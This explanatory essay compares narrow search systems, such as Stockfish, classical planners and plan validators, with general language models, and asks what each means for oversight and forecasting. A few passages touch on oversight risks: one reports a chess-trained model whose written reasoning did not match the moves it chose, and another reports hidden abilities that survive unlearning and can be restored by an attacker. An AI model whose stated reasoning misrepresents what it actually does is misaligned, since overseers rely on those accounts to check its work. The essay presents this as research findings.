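# Narrow search systems and general AI models: which does better, and what that means for oversight and forecasting

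## What general models, search systems and checkers are

A general model is a large language model trained on broad data and used for many kinds of task, from drafting letters to writing software. A narrow system is a program built or trained for one kind of problem, such as a chess engine or a program that plans deliveries. Many narrow systems rely on search, which means they systematically generate possible moves, plans or proofs and compare them before choosing one.

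It is hard to guess which sort of program will do better at a given task. General models now prove conjectures that had been open for decades, yet they lose at chess to Stockfish, a free program that runs on an ordinary laptop. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu note in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) that even leading models still struggle at chess, often making simple blunders or illegal moves.

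This uneven pattern matters for oversight, which here means finding out whether an AI's work is correct and acceptable. AI agents can produce more work than anyone has time to read, so a narrow program that checked it quickly and predictably would help a great deal, where one exists. The pattern also complicates forecasting. A model that plays weak chess unaided could download Stockfish and play superb chess, or write its own search program, and forecasters must decide which of these counts as the model's ability.

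### Well-defined domains

Search works best where a program can simulate its options exactly and measure the results exactly. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, chose chess as a first problem for thinking machines partly because its moves and its goal are both "sharply defined". A domain well defined in this sense has four properties.

It has known rules, so a program can list every permitted step and compute the effect of each. It has a fully described state, which means that nothing outside the program's data affects what may happen next. In chess, this state includes slightly more than the arrangement of the pieces. Shannon's definition of a position also covers whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved, the last move, and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move, because the rules on castling, en passant captures and draws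 depend on these facts. It allows easy simulation, since a program can play out a line of moves, discard it and start again, using only computing time. Finally, it has a testable outcome, which a mechanical procedure can judge.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a post quoted by Willison (2025), similarly says that an environment in which an AI practises a task has to be resettable, efficient and rewardable. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists six conditions for a well structured problem. One is that the solver's picture of the world should predict with complete accuracy what an action will do, and another is that solving the problem should take only a practicable amount of computation. Simon also thought the boundary between well structured and ill structured problems was vague, so it is better to place problems on a scale between the two.

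Chess ranks near the top, though Simon had doubts even about chess. The best move is exactly defined in principle, but in most positions nobody can compute it. A program instead picks the move with the highest approximate score, which may still lose. It is therefore much harder to check whether a single move was good than to check who won a finished game.

Automated planning is the search for a sequence of actions that turns a starting situation into a desired one. Researchers write planning problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) illustrates it with trucks and packages. A domain file sets out the kinds of object, the possible relations between them and the available actions, such as driving a truck between connected cities. A task file names the particular trucks and packages,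 the starting facts and the goal. Together the two files define the problem exactly, as the rules of chess define the game, but they may not describe a real haulage firm correctly.

In a formal proof, every step must follow a fixed rule of inference. A program can check the finished proof, so the test of success is as good as in any domain. Finding the steps is harder than checking them. As Simon pointed out, someone looking for a proof may work backwards from statements still unproved, borrow the shape of a different proof, or switch to another language, and nobody can list all such methods in advance. By contrast, a program can easily list the 30 or so legal moves open to a chess player.

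Office work tends to be poorly defined. Someone who drafts a paper for a company's board relies on rules that are only partly written down and on facts that colleagues know but haven't recorded. There is no simulator of the board, and its members may disagree about whether the paper was any good. Simon's own example was an architect designing a house, who starts without a definite test of success and keeps discovering new options. The work can also be slow to check. Anyone can check a finished sudoku quickly, but Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Still, office jobs can combine tasks as well defined as chess, such as adding up expense claims, with less defined ones, such as deciding whether an odd claim is reasonable.

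Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. The properties that let a search program work on a task therefore also let a general model train on it, so a high place on this scale does not mean that search will do better.

### How search works

A game tree starts from the current position and branches for every legal move, then for every reply, and so on until each line of play ends. A-player with the whole tree could play perfectly by working backwards from the final results. Shannon calculated that chess has far too many variations for this. With 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10^120 variations. A machine that examined a million variations a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

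Programs therefore look only a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions with an evaluation function, which gives a positive number when White stands better. Shannon's rough version counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracts half a point for each pawn weakness, and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. If White has an extra bishop and Black has two extra pawns, the score is +1 before the adjustments for pawn weaknesses and legal moves. The score is useless in the middle of an exchange, since a player who has just taken a queen looks nine points ahead until the opponent takes one back. Shannon proposed following captures and checks until the position settles before evaluating it, and engines still do this in some form.

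The minimax procedure uses these estimates to choose a move. It assumes that each side picks its best option by the same measure. Shannon drew a tree in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The nine scores below are illustrative, but they give the three moves the same values as in Shannon's drawing.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
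|---|---|---|
| A | +4, +1, +6 | +1 |
| B | −7, 0, +3 | −7 |
| C | +2, −6, +5 | −6 |

Black chooses second and prefers low numbers, so each of White's moves is worth the minimum of its row. White then picks the move with the highest minimum, which is move A at +1. The +5 in the bottom row does not affect the decision, because Black would never allow it.

Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same decision as minimax while evaluating fewer positions. Suppose the program reads the table from left to right and from top to bottom. After the first row, it has established that White can get at least +1 from move A. The first reply to move B scores −7, so Black can hold White to −7 there. B therefore cannot beat A, and the program skips the other two replies, which is called a cut-off. The saving grows quickly in larger trees, provided the program looks at good moves first. With 30 moves in every position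 and a search of two moves by each side, plain minimax evaluates 810,000 final positions, while alpha-beta with perfect ordering evaluates about 1,800.

An alpha-beta cut-off never changes the answer, but Stockfish also uses shortcuts that can. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes one that assumes passing would be worse than any real move. This is usually true, but not in positions where every available move weakens the player's position.

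Monte Carlo tree search puts most of its effort into promising lines of play, so its tree grows unevenly. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver and colleagues introduced, guides this search with a neural network. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win) that estimates the result of the game. The search uses the probabilities to consider fewer moves at each position and the value to look fewer moves ahead, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes.

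Each round of the search has four phases, which *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of such methods, calls selection, expansion, evaluation and backpropagation. During selection the program walks down the tree from the current position, and at each point it takes the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value the program has found so far for a move, P is the network's probability for that move, n is the number of times the program has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves from the position, and c sets how much the program explores. Say c is 1 and N is 16. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 12 tries and an average of 0.10, so it scores 0.10 + 0.6 × 4/13, or about 0.28. Move B has a probability of 0.3, 3 tries and an average of 0.20, so it scores 0.20 + 0.3 × 4/4 = 0.50. A third move, with one try and a bad result, scores lower than B. The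 program therefore tries B next, although the network initially gave A a higher probability.

When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it (expansion) and runs the network on it (evaluation). The program then uses the new value to update the averages along the path (backpropagation). If the value is −0.20 for the player who chose B, the average for B drops from 0.20 to 0.10. After many rounds, the program plays the move it has tried most often. AlphaZero's network also learns from these searches. The program plays against itself, and training moves the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices and its values closer to the results of the games. As a result, the search is very selective. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

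AlphaZero's search uses exact rules to compute the position after a move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game, according to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). The same paper introduced MuZero, a successor that learns its own simulator. MuZero searches over what *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls learned hidden states instead of real board positions. It can therefore work where nobody has supplied the rules, but the predictions it uses to look ahead may be wrong.

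### Reasoning written as text

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Models trained to reason write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain of thought. Dionisopoulos and colleagues interpret it as a self-guided search, and a model's notes on a chess position can look like one, with a candidate move, a likely reply, and then a switch to another candidate.

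The resemblance is loose, though. No separate program holds the board, so the model must keep track of the position through its own text and can mistakenly treat a captured knight as still on the board. The model may also miss the one reply that refutes its plan, because nothing makes it consider every reply. Minimax with alpha-beta skips a reply only after establishing that the reply cannot affect the result.

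*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) combines language models with search in two ways. In external search, an ordinary program runs Monte Carlo tree search using probabilities and values from a language model. In one version, the model also supplies the positions and legal moves, and when its output is malformed, the program gives that branch a value of minus infinity so that the search avoids it. In internal search, the model is trained to write out a small search tree as text, up to three levels deep, and then name a move. The model was trained only on game data, so it is a narrow system despite its language-model architecture.

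A model's written reasoning can also be inconsistent with what it does, which matters for oversight. Dionisopoulos and colleagues first trained a model to predict the best chess move directly, then applied reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model played well, but its written reasoning was inconsistent with the moves it chose. When they instead trained a model on whole sequences of moves, it played about as well and its reasoning matched its moves. This mismatch can't occur in a minimax search, because the scores in the tree determine the move.

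### Solvers, checkers and learned experts

The conclusions we can draw from a narrow system's output depend on how the system produces it. A solver, such as a classical planner, finds answers to problems stated in a formal language. If a truck and a package are in Paris and the goal is to get the package to London, the planner returns a plan such as "load, drive, unload". The planners that Corrêa and colleagues used for comparison run on a single processor core and typically finish within seconds.

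A checker tests whether a proposed answer meets the formal statement of the problem. It does not search for answers itself. The plan validator VAL is one example. Such a validator goes through a plan one action at a time, testing whether the action's conditions hold at that point and then applying its effects. At the end, it tests whether the goal holds. It would reject the plan "drive to London, unload" at the second step, because the package is still in Paris.

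Learned experts get their judgement from training, and they can be strong and still be wrong. For example, the chess engine Stockfish used to evaluate positions using features and weights that people had designed and tuned. Recent versions use a neural network, whose estimates are usually excellent but come with no proof. A single engine can combine fallible estimates, such as a score of +0.8, with exact results, such as its list of legal moves or a checkmate it has traced through every possible defence.

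Soundness and completeness are guarantees that a planner or a validator can offer and a learned expert cannot. A checker is sound if it never accepts an invalid answer, and a solver is sound if it never returns one. A solver is complete if it finds an answer whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. Corrêa and colleagues allowed their planners 30 minutes and 8 gibibytes of memory per task, and even a complete planner can fail to find an existing answer within those limits.

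A language model that writes plans is neither sound nor complete. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through the validator VAL and discarded those that failed, which makes the model and validator together sound. The combination is still incomplete, so when it returns no plan, the task may still be solvable. A complete planner that has exhausted every reachable state without meeting the goal has shown that no plan exists.

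A checker is sound only relative to a specification, the formal statement of what counts as a correct or acceptable answer. If the goal mentions only the package, VAL will accept a plan that sends the truck to London by way of Rome, because that plan meets the specification. Oversight is meant to ensure that work is acceptable as well as correct, but a checker can't test for requirements that nobody wrote down. Simon believed that most problems people face are ill structured and become well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver. Whoever writes the specification does that preparation, and a sound checker won't catch mistakes in the specification itself.

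### Elo ratings

The usual measure of strength at chess, for people and programs alike, is the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, give the standard formula, which amounts to

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

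where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Equal ratings give 1/2. For d = 400 the power of ten is 10^(−1), or 0.1, and the expected score is 1/1.1, about 0.91. The stronger player should take about 91 points from 100 games. The formula is silent on how: 91 wins and 9 losses would do it, and so would 82 wins and 18 draws. At d = 800 the expected score is about 0.99.

After an event, a player's rating rises or falls in proportion to the gap between the actual and the expected score. A rating therefore depends on the opponents a player has met, and ratings from different pools of players can't be compared directly. US Chess, the American federation, runs six separate rating systems and uses a formula to convert ratings from FIDE, the world federation. A FIDE rating of 2500 becomes 2570, while one of 1500 becomes about 1277, so adding or subtracting a fixed number would not work. Dionisopoulos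 and colleagues cite 3652 for Stockfish on a list of computer programs and 2895 for a DeepMind network that played blitz on the website Lichess. Because these ratings also come from different pools, putting the difference of 757 into the expected-score formula would not give a usable prediction.

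## The case for specialised search in well-defined domains

The fullest case for specialised search comes from automated planning, especially from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that a language model cannot plan or check plans by itself. They describe it as a huge store of approximate knowledge that is useful for suggesting plans, and they want programs with exact rules to check those plans.

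Blocksworld is a toy domain in which one hand stacks blocks on a table. A classical planner stores the state as a list of facts, such as "yellow is on orange" and "the hand is empty". When the hand lifts yellow off orange, the planner deletes those facts and adds new ones, such as "the hand holds yellow". It updates the facts the same way at step 40 as at step 1, so errors don't build up. It also covers the alternatives systematically.

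If the problem is described correctly, a sound planner's answer does not need to be checked. This matters most where nobody can undo a mistake. In the puzzle Sokoban, for example, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a single push into a corner can lose the game. Each answer also takes very little computation.

Kambhampati and colleagues also doubt language models on theoretical grounds, because a model spends a constant amount of time on each token. A yes or no answer on whether a theorem follows from some axioms therefore comes as quickly for a hard theorem as for an easy one. Yet no procedure can settle all such questions, let alone in a fixed time. They conclude that the model is recalling something similar from its training, which they call approximate retrieval. A model can write out more steps for a harder problem, but they argue that this changes the question, and they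 report that such prompting did little to improve planning in their own tests.

### PlanBench and scrambled names

Many early claims about models' planning ability were based on everyday tasks, often in simulated kitchens and homes, where a model might recall a typical plan instead of working one out. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses randomly generated problems from two planning-competition domains, Blocksworld and Logistics (delivering packages by truck and plane). A program translates each problem into English, translates the model's answer back into formal actions and runs a validator on them, so nobody has to judge whether a plan looks sensible.

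In one example, yellow stands on orange, red stands on blue, and the goal is to put orange on red. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, gave a valid six-step plan, but two of the steps moved red to the table unnecessarily. Four steps would have been enough: lift yellow off orange, put it down, pick up orange and stack it on red. The benchmark's main test accepts any valid plan, and a separate test asks for the shortest one.

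GPT-4 solved 206 of the 600 Blocksworld problems, or 34%. When it was given a series of legal actions and asked only for the resulting state, it was right 32% of the time. It scored highest, 87%, on a test where the worked example in the prompt already contained a plan that solved the new problem, as one would expect if it relied on retrieval.

PlanBench also tests for retrieval directly. Words like "stack" and "truck" carry everyday knowledge that could help a model guess, so the benchmark includes versions that replace the names with misleading words or random strings. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) also uses this test, replacing "on" with "pred7" and "stack" with "act3". The change doesn't affect a planner, because the rules connecting the symbols stay the same.

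Scrambling the names in the problems sharply lowered the scores of 2024's language models. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did best on the plain problems, solving 376 out of 600, but it solved only 5 when the names were scrambled. GPT-4 still solved only 10% when the researchers gave it the key for translating the strange names back into ordinary ones, so difficulty reading the problems is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A system that could combine two easy steps, translating and then planning, should have recovered most of its usual score.

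### The 2024 tests of o1

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Within about a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati ran it on PlanBench. It solved 587 of the 600 plain Blocksworld problems, but only 317 when the names were misleading and 224 when they were new random strings. Fast Downward, a classical planner that accepts any domain written in PDDL, solved all 600 in all three versions.

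These problems had at most five blocks, and o1-preview did much worse on bigger ones. The researchers wrote 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest solutions took 20 to 40 steps. The model solved 24% of them, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 steps.

Valmeekam and colleagues also took 100 small problems and added a condition that made the goal impossible. The model recognised 27 as unsolvable, gave an empty answer to 19 and produced a full plan, which had to be wrong, for the other 54. It also called 11.5% of solvable problems impossible when the problems used random strings for names. Knowing that a problem has no solution can matter in practice, and the researchers give the example of a security analyst who wants to certify that no sequence of steps would let an attacker into a system.

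Running o1-preview cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. On plain problems, o1-preview took an average of 40 seconds each, while Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second on a personal computer.

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), a longer study by the same group, added harder domains. In these, o1-preview solved 94% of Logistics problems with ordinary names and 52% with random names, but only 7 of 55 small Sokoban puzzles.

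The results supported the group's points about long plans, impossible goals, guarantees and cost, but counted against its theory of retrieval. o1 solved more than a third of the problems written in newly invented random strings, which a model that only recalled plans should not have been able to do, and the researchers now called it an "approximate reasoner". The scores are also out of date. In later tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 planning tasks, while the best classical planner solved 234.

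### LLM-Modulo: the model proposes and critics test

Kambhampati and colleagues wanted to keep the breadth of language models without trusting their plans. Their design, LLM-Modulo, puts a language model in a loop with programs called critics. It could be used, for example, to plan a three-day trip for under $1,000.

1. The user describes the problem, and the model helps to fill in missing details, such as dates.
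2. The model proposes a complete itinerary.
3. Converters, which may also be language models, rewrite the itinerary in the form each critic needs, such as a table of costs.
4. The critics test it. The budget critic adds up the costs and gets $1,150.
5. A controller merges the critics' complaints into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

The loop stops when every critic responsible for correctness accepts the plan, or when the attempts run out. Feedback can range from "try again" to a list of every error, and some critics can suggest a repair. An expert approves the rules of the domain once, and a user settles the details of each problem, but no one guides the model between attempts, partly because a person who knows the answer may steer the model towards it without noticing.

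Kambhampati and colleagues divide the critics into hard and soft. Hard critics, such as the plan validator VAL or a program that compares the total cost with the budget, test correctness and make the whole loop sound. Soft critics, which may be language models, judge matters such as style or whether a plan suits the user's tastes, and they offer no guarantee.

Hard critics can still fail. The framework counts unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs, as hard critics, but a faulty program can pass every test written for it. Even VAL relies on a description of the domain, which a language model may have helped to draft. *Grading the Graders* (2026) reports a verifier that passed all 42 of its test cases but failed in use because the language model being tested gave it the wrong subproblems.

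The loop is also limited to plans that the model proposes. With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds of feedback, success rose to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics. In Blocksworld with misleading names, success reached only about 10%, because the model rarely suggested anything close to a working plan.

Kambhampati and colleagues report an experiment in which GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points matched. It did worse when it criticised its own answers, because it rejected correct colourings and moved on to wrong ones. A sound external critic does not reject correct colourings.

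Valmeekam and colleagues later put o1-preview in the same kind of loop, for up to ten rounds.

| Problems | Solved alone | Solved in the loop | Cost alone | Cost in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 20 or more steps | 24% | 98% | $52 | $139 |
| Sokoban | 13% | 44% | $43 | $203 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 64% | 94% | $27 | $56 |
| Travel planning | 10% | 65% | $68 | $432 |
| Trip planning, 10 cities | 4% | 16% | $131 | $535 |

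The remaining failures are also safer, because the loop returns no plan instead of a wrong one. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the feedback rather than from having several tries, and Valmeekam and colleagues concede that they could not tell how the model used the critiques. They also found that a much weaker model with a checker could beat a stronger one without it on a set of calendar problems. GPT-4o-mini, with up to 50 rounds of checking, scored 97% for $2.48, while o1-mini alone scored 94% for $2.70.

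Kambhampati and colleagues agree that a classical planner is far more efficient than the LLM-Modulo loop when it can solve the problem directly. They designed LLM-Modulo for problems that are awkward to state in a planner's language, such as planning a holiday with varied sights on a budget. *SokoBench* (2026) tests a simpler arrangement, in which the model only writes the formal problem and planners such as Fast Downward solve it. This was considerably slower than letting the model reason alone, so using a fast planner does not always make the whole system fast.

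Some researchers still use the framework. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026), for example, starts from it and calls the planning abilities of language models "contested".

### Comprehensive AI Services

Kambhampati's group mainly wants correct plans. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned a related preference for bounded systems into a safety proposal called Comprehensive AI Services. In the short definition that Sotala (2020) records, a service delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time. A classical planner with a time limit fits this definition well.

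Drexler uses translation as an example. An excellent translation system might need to know a lot of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task is still to turn one text into another. Training it for quality and efficiency would push it to use its computation only on the text it is translating. Unlike a chess engine or a planner, Drexler's services may therefore have very broad knowledge even though their tasks are bounded.

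The usual argument for building a single general agent is that it could learn any task and improve itself. Drexler replies that improving AI is a collection of tasks, such as designing networks, testing systems and studying user feedback. Separate services can do these tasks, and their results go into the next generation of services. AI could then improve AI very quickly without any one system rewriting itself. A deployed translator, for example, would have no means of redesigning itself, and engineers could test it thoroughly before release. People with a new need would ask a development service for a new product. A later research programme, Guaranteed Safe AI, also seeks checkable systems but aims for formal proof.

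Drexler acknowledged that this would still leave dangers. Services could help criminals or help someone build a risky self-modifying agent, and several linked services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He also thought that people would probably build general agents unless someone actively prevented it.

The report's forecast has been only partly right. Companies do sell AI as services, but they often run many of those services on the same general model. Specialisation still has prominent advocates. The blog post *The intelligent AI-based instruments of the future* (2026) reprints the abstract of a paper in which Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two colleagues call artificial general intelligence a flawed concept for describing the future of AI.

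### The difficulty of making a capable system narrow

One objection to this programme is that strong narrow systems may be hard to build without first building a general one. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) hope that narrow systems will be easier to understand and verify, but say that the best AI in any particular domain is now a general system. Chess is an exception, but the claim is true of programming and many other domains.

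The first question is whether a network can learn a hard skill from examples of that skill alone. The artificial task used to test this gives the network four switches and 64 data bits, with four of the data bits assigned to each switch. If only one switch is on, the network must determine whether that switch's four bits contain an odd number of ones. If all four switches are on, it must do the same for all 16 assigned bits together.

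The researchers trained 40 networks only on the 16-bit question, with 2 billion examples each, and none learned it. They trained another 40 on a mixture of the 16-bit question and the four easy ones, and 27 learned the hard question, typically within 200 million examples. A likely explanation is that the network learns from the easy questions to work out an answer for each group of 4 bits, and then only has to combine the four answers. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad collection of text. The experiment shows that broad training can be necessary for a narrow skill, but not how often it is.

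The alternative is to start with a general model and make a smaller one from it. Pruning deletes parts of a network, usually those that matter least to the desired skill, and then trains the remaining network to recover lost performance. Distillation trains a new, smaller network to imitate the large one's outputs. Michaud and colleagues compared both methods with training from scratch, using Python code as the narrow domain. For a given model size and amount of data, a pruned version of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B predicted code better than models made in the other two ways. Pruning also did best on a small test with handwritten even digits.

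But the wanted skill was not confined to one part of the model. After some retraining, a language model pruned at random did as well as one pruned of the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. In the networks trained on the artificial task, two unrelated skills were often so entangled that pruning for one left traces of the other. Adding a training penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero removed the unwanted skill in the network examined. The paper did not test whether the pruned language models had lost their other abilities, which is what matters for safety.

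*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) finds that a model can behave as if it lacks an ability that an attacker can still restore, and that distilling the model into a new one discards such hidden abilities. Making a narrow model by unlearning without distillation takes less compute but may therefore be less safe. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives more encouraging evidence for removing abilities directly. It locates some abilities in particular attention heads, which are small components of a language model, and removes them by disabling those heads. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a way to keep one domain and make a model forget the rest. This method also starts from a general model, and it suits only cases where nobody trains the model further afterwards.

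The objection is serious for learned experts that need broad skills, but it does not apply to Fast Downward or VAL, which are handwritten and have no hidden abilities to remove. It also weakens Drexler's argument less than it might seem to, because he accepted broad training and broad knowledge and wanted to avoid only the general agent. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether a general model is a large collection of separate skills or its intelligence comes from a single unified method. Engineers should be able to extract the skills they want in the first case, but a narrow system may never be as strong in the second.

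### Predictions

If the case for specialised search is right, a good planner or game engine should beat general models wherever the rules are exact, and its lead should grow as problems get longer. General models should also score much lower when meaningless strings replace familiar names. A general model that matched specialised systems on long problems with meaningless names would be strong evidence against the view, at least as its proponents stated it in 2024.

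The view also implies that general models will keep producing plans for impossible goals, and that a sound external checker will help them more than self-critique does. A narrow solver should remain far cheaper per answer, though a fair comparison has to include the work of stating the problem formally. Drexler's version also predicts that organisations will see little extra value in a general agent once they can get bounded services for each task.

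However, no benchmark score can refute the claim about guarantees. A general model could solve every problem in a test and still get the next one wrong, and a user without a checker would have no way to tell. A guarantee is worth more when an undetected mistake would do more harm, so it matters little for a holiday itinerary and a lot for a certificate that nobody can break into a network.

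## The case that general training overtakes specialised design

The opposing view is that a specialised system's lead is usually temporary. People build what they know about a problem into a program, which does well for some years until a simpler method using far more computation overtakes it. In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, presents this as the main lesson of 70 years of AI research.

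### Sutton's argument

Sutton says most AI researchers have worked as though the computation available to them would stay constant, in which case adding human knowledge would be about the only way to improve a program. But the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, so far more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. Building in human knowledge tends to complicate programs in ways that make this extra computation hard to use. Sutton accepts that the two approaches could in principle be combined, but points out that working on one leaves researchers less time for the other.

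In each of the essay's examples, built-in knowledge helped at first, then progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from scaling up computation. Most computer-chess researchers wanted programs that understood chess as people do, but in 1997 a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The same happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that also learned from self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

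Sutton's argument supports search as well as learning. He names them as the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation they get. The program that beat Kasparov could only play chess, yet Sutton counts it as a win for general methods. The history of Stockfish also fits his argument, since a neural network replaced its handwritten evaluation while the search stayed.

A general method is different from a general model. The self-taught AlphaZero fits Sutton's argument completely and is still a narrow system. The conclusion that general models will overtake narrow systems needs another premise, which "The Bitter Lesson" doesn't argue for. The premise could be that broad training produces skills that narrow training can't, as in the artificial task with switches that Michaud and colleagues devised, or that companies put so much computation into general models that nobody keeps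 up in any single domain.

### o1-ioi and o3

OpenAI has run a nearly direct test of hand-built structure. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1-ioi, a system its engineers adapted for programming contests, with o3, a later and more general model. The main contest was the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), an annual programming competition for school students. It had six problems worth a total of 600 points. Each problem is split into subtasks, so a correct program that is too slow for the largest inputs still earns some points. Contestants had ten hours and could submit up to 50 programs per problem.

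The engineers made o1-ioi by giving o1 more reinforcement learning on programming problems. They then designed a procedure for choosing what to submit:

1. Split each problem into its subtasks, and have the model write 10,000 programs for each one.
2. Have the model write generators that produce 256 random test inputs, along with validators that screen out improper inputs.
3. Put programs in the same group if their outputs agree on every test input.
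4. Rank the groups with a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests, using weights tuned on earlier olympiads.
5. Submit the top program from the top group for each subtask in turn, starting with the hardest, until the 50 submissions run out.

OpenAI used a much simpler method for o3, putting the whole problem in one prompt, sampling 1,024 programs and submitting the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. OpenAI also entered both systems in simulated contests from Codeforces, a website where strong programmers compete for ratings.

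| System | How it chose programs | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | No added procedure | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi | No added procedure (at the IOI, 50 at random) | 1807 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | Rejected programs that failed the public tests | 2092 | – |
| o1-ioi | Full procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | No added procedure (at the IOI, the 50 with the most computation) | 2724 | 395.64 |

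These Codeforces ratings belong to one pool, so subtracting them makes sense. If they behave like Elo ratings, o3's 510-point lead over the full o1-ioi means it would finish ahead about 95% of the time.

The hand-built procedure accounts for 407 of the 541 rating points by which the full o1-ioi beat o1, and 285 of those came from the simple filter on public tests. At the olympiad, however, it left many of the model's good programs unsubmitted. When OpenAI dropped the procedure and allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 362.14, just over the gold-medal line of about 360. o3 cleared the line with the ordinary 50 submissions.

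Part of the explanation is that o3 had learned to check its own work. When a fast program is hard to verify, o3 often writes a second, slow one that tries every possibility, then compares their outputs on small inputs. For a problem about the shortest route through thousands of towns, for example, the slow program could try every order of five towns. This check emerged during reinforcement learning and was not designed by OpenAI's engineers.

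The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of design, because o3 also had more training computation and fresher data. This doesn't weaken Sutton's argument, which is that computation overtakes design. But OpenAI did not report what o3 would have scored with the o1-ioi procedure added, so the experiment can't show that such procedures had become useless.

Later contests suggest they had not. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes how a similar mixture of mass generation, grouping and ranking brought gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, to gold level on the 2025 problems. In August 2026, while that year's contest was still going on, a specialised system from the chip company NVIDIA scored 535.4 on its problems. The best human contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily Online's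 *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026).

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) explains how the NVIDIA system worked. A language model with extra training on contest problems wrote 200 programs per problem, and a selection routine submitted ten that differed from one another. The scores went back into the prompt for the next round, with up to five rounds in total. On the 2025 problems, this loop raised the score of one version of the model from 304 points for a single attempt to 502.

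The team also made changes for the 2026 contest, such as writing 1,000 programs in the last round and testing them against each other. These changes may have added little. When the team later ran the standard loop five times, it averaged 521.72 and once reached 545.8, higher than the live result. Ficek and colleagues had also dropped one piece of the older design by showing the model all the subtasks and letting it decide which to attempt. They report that it then needs far fewer attempts than systems that split the problem up by hand.

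### Olympiad mathematics from 2024 to 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives contestants two sessions of four and a half hours to write proofs for six problems, each worth seven points. In 2024, two specialised DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together finished one point short of a gold medal. The original AlphaGeometry pairs a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that derives facts about a figure by fixed rules. AlphaProof works in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

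AlphaProof treats proving as a one-player game. Suppose it has to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. The proof state lists what it may assume and what it still has to show. A move is a tactic, which is a command that Lean carries out on that state. One tactic might rewrite n² + n as n(n + 1). Another might split the problem into two cases, n even and n odd. Lean rejects illegal tactics and computes the new state after legal ones, much as the rules of chess do in AlphaZero's search.

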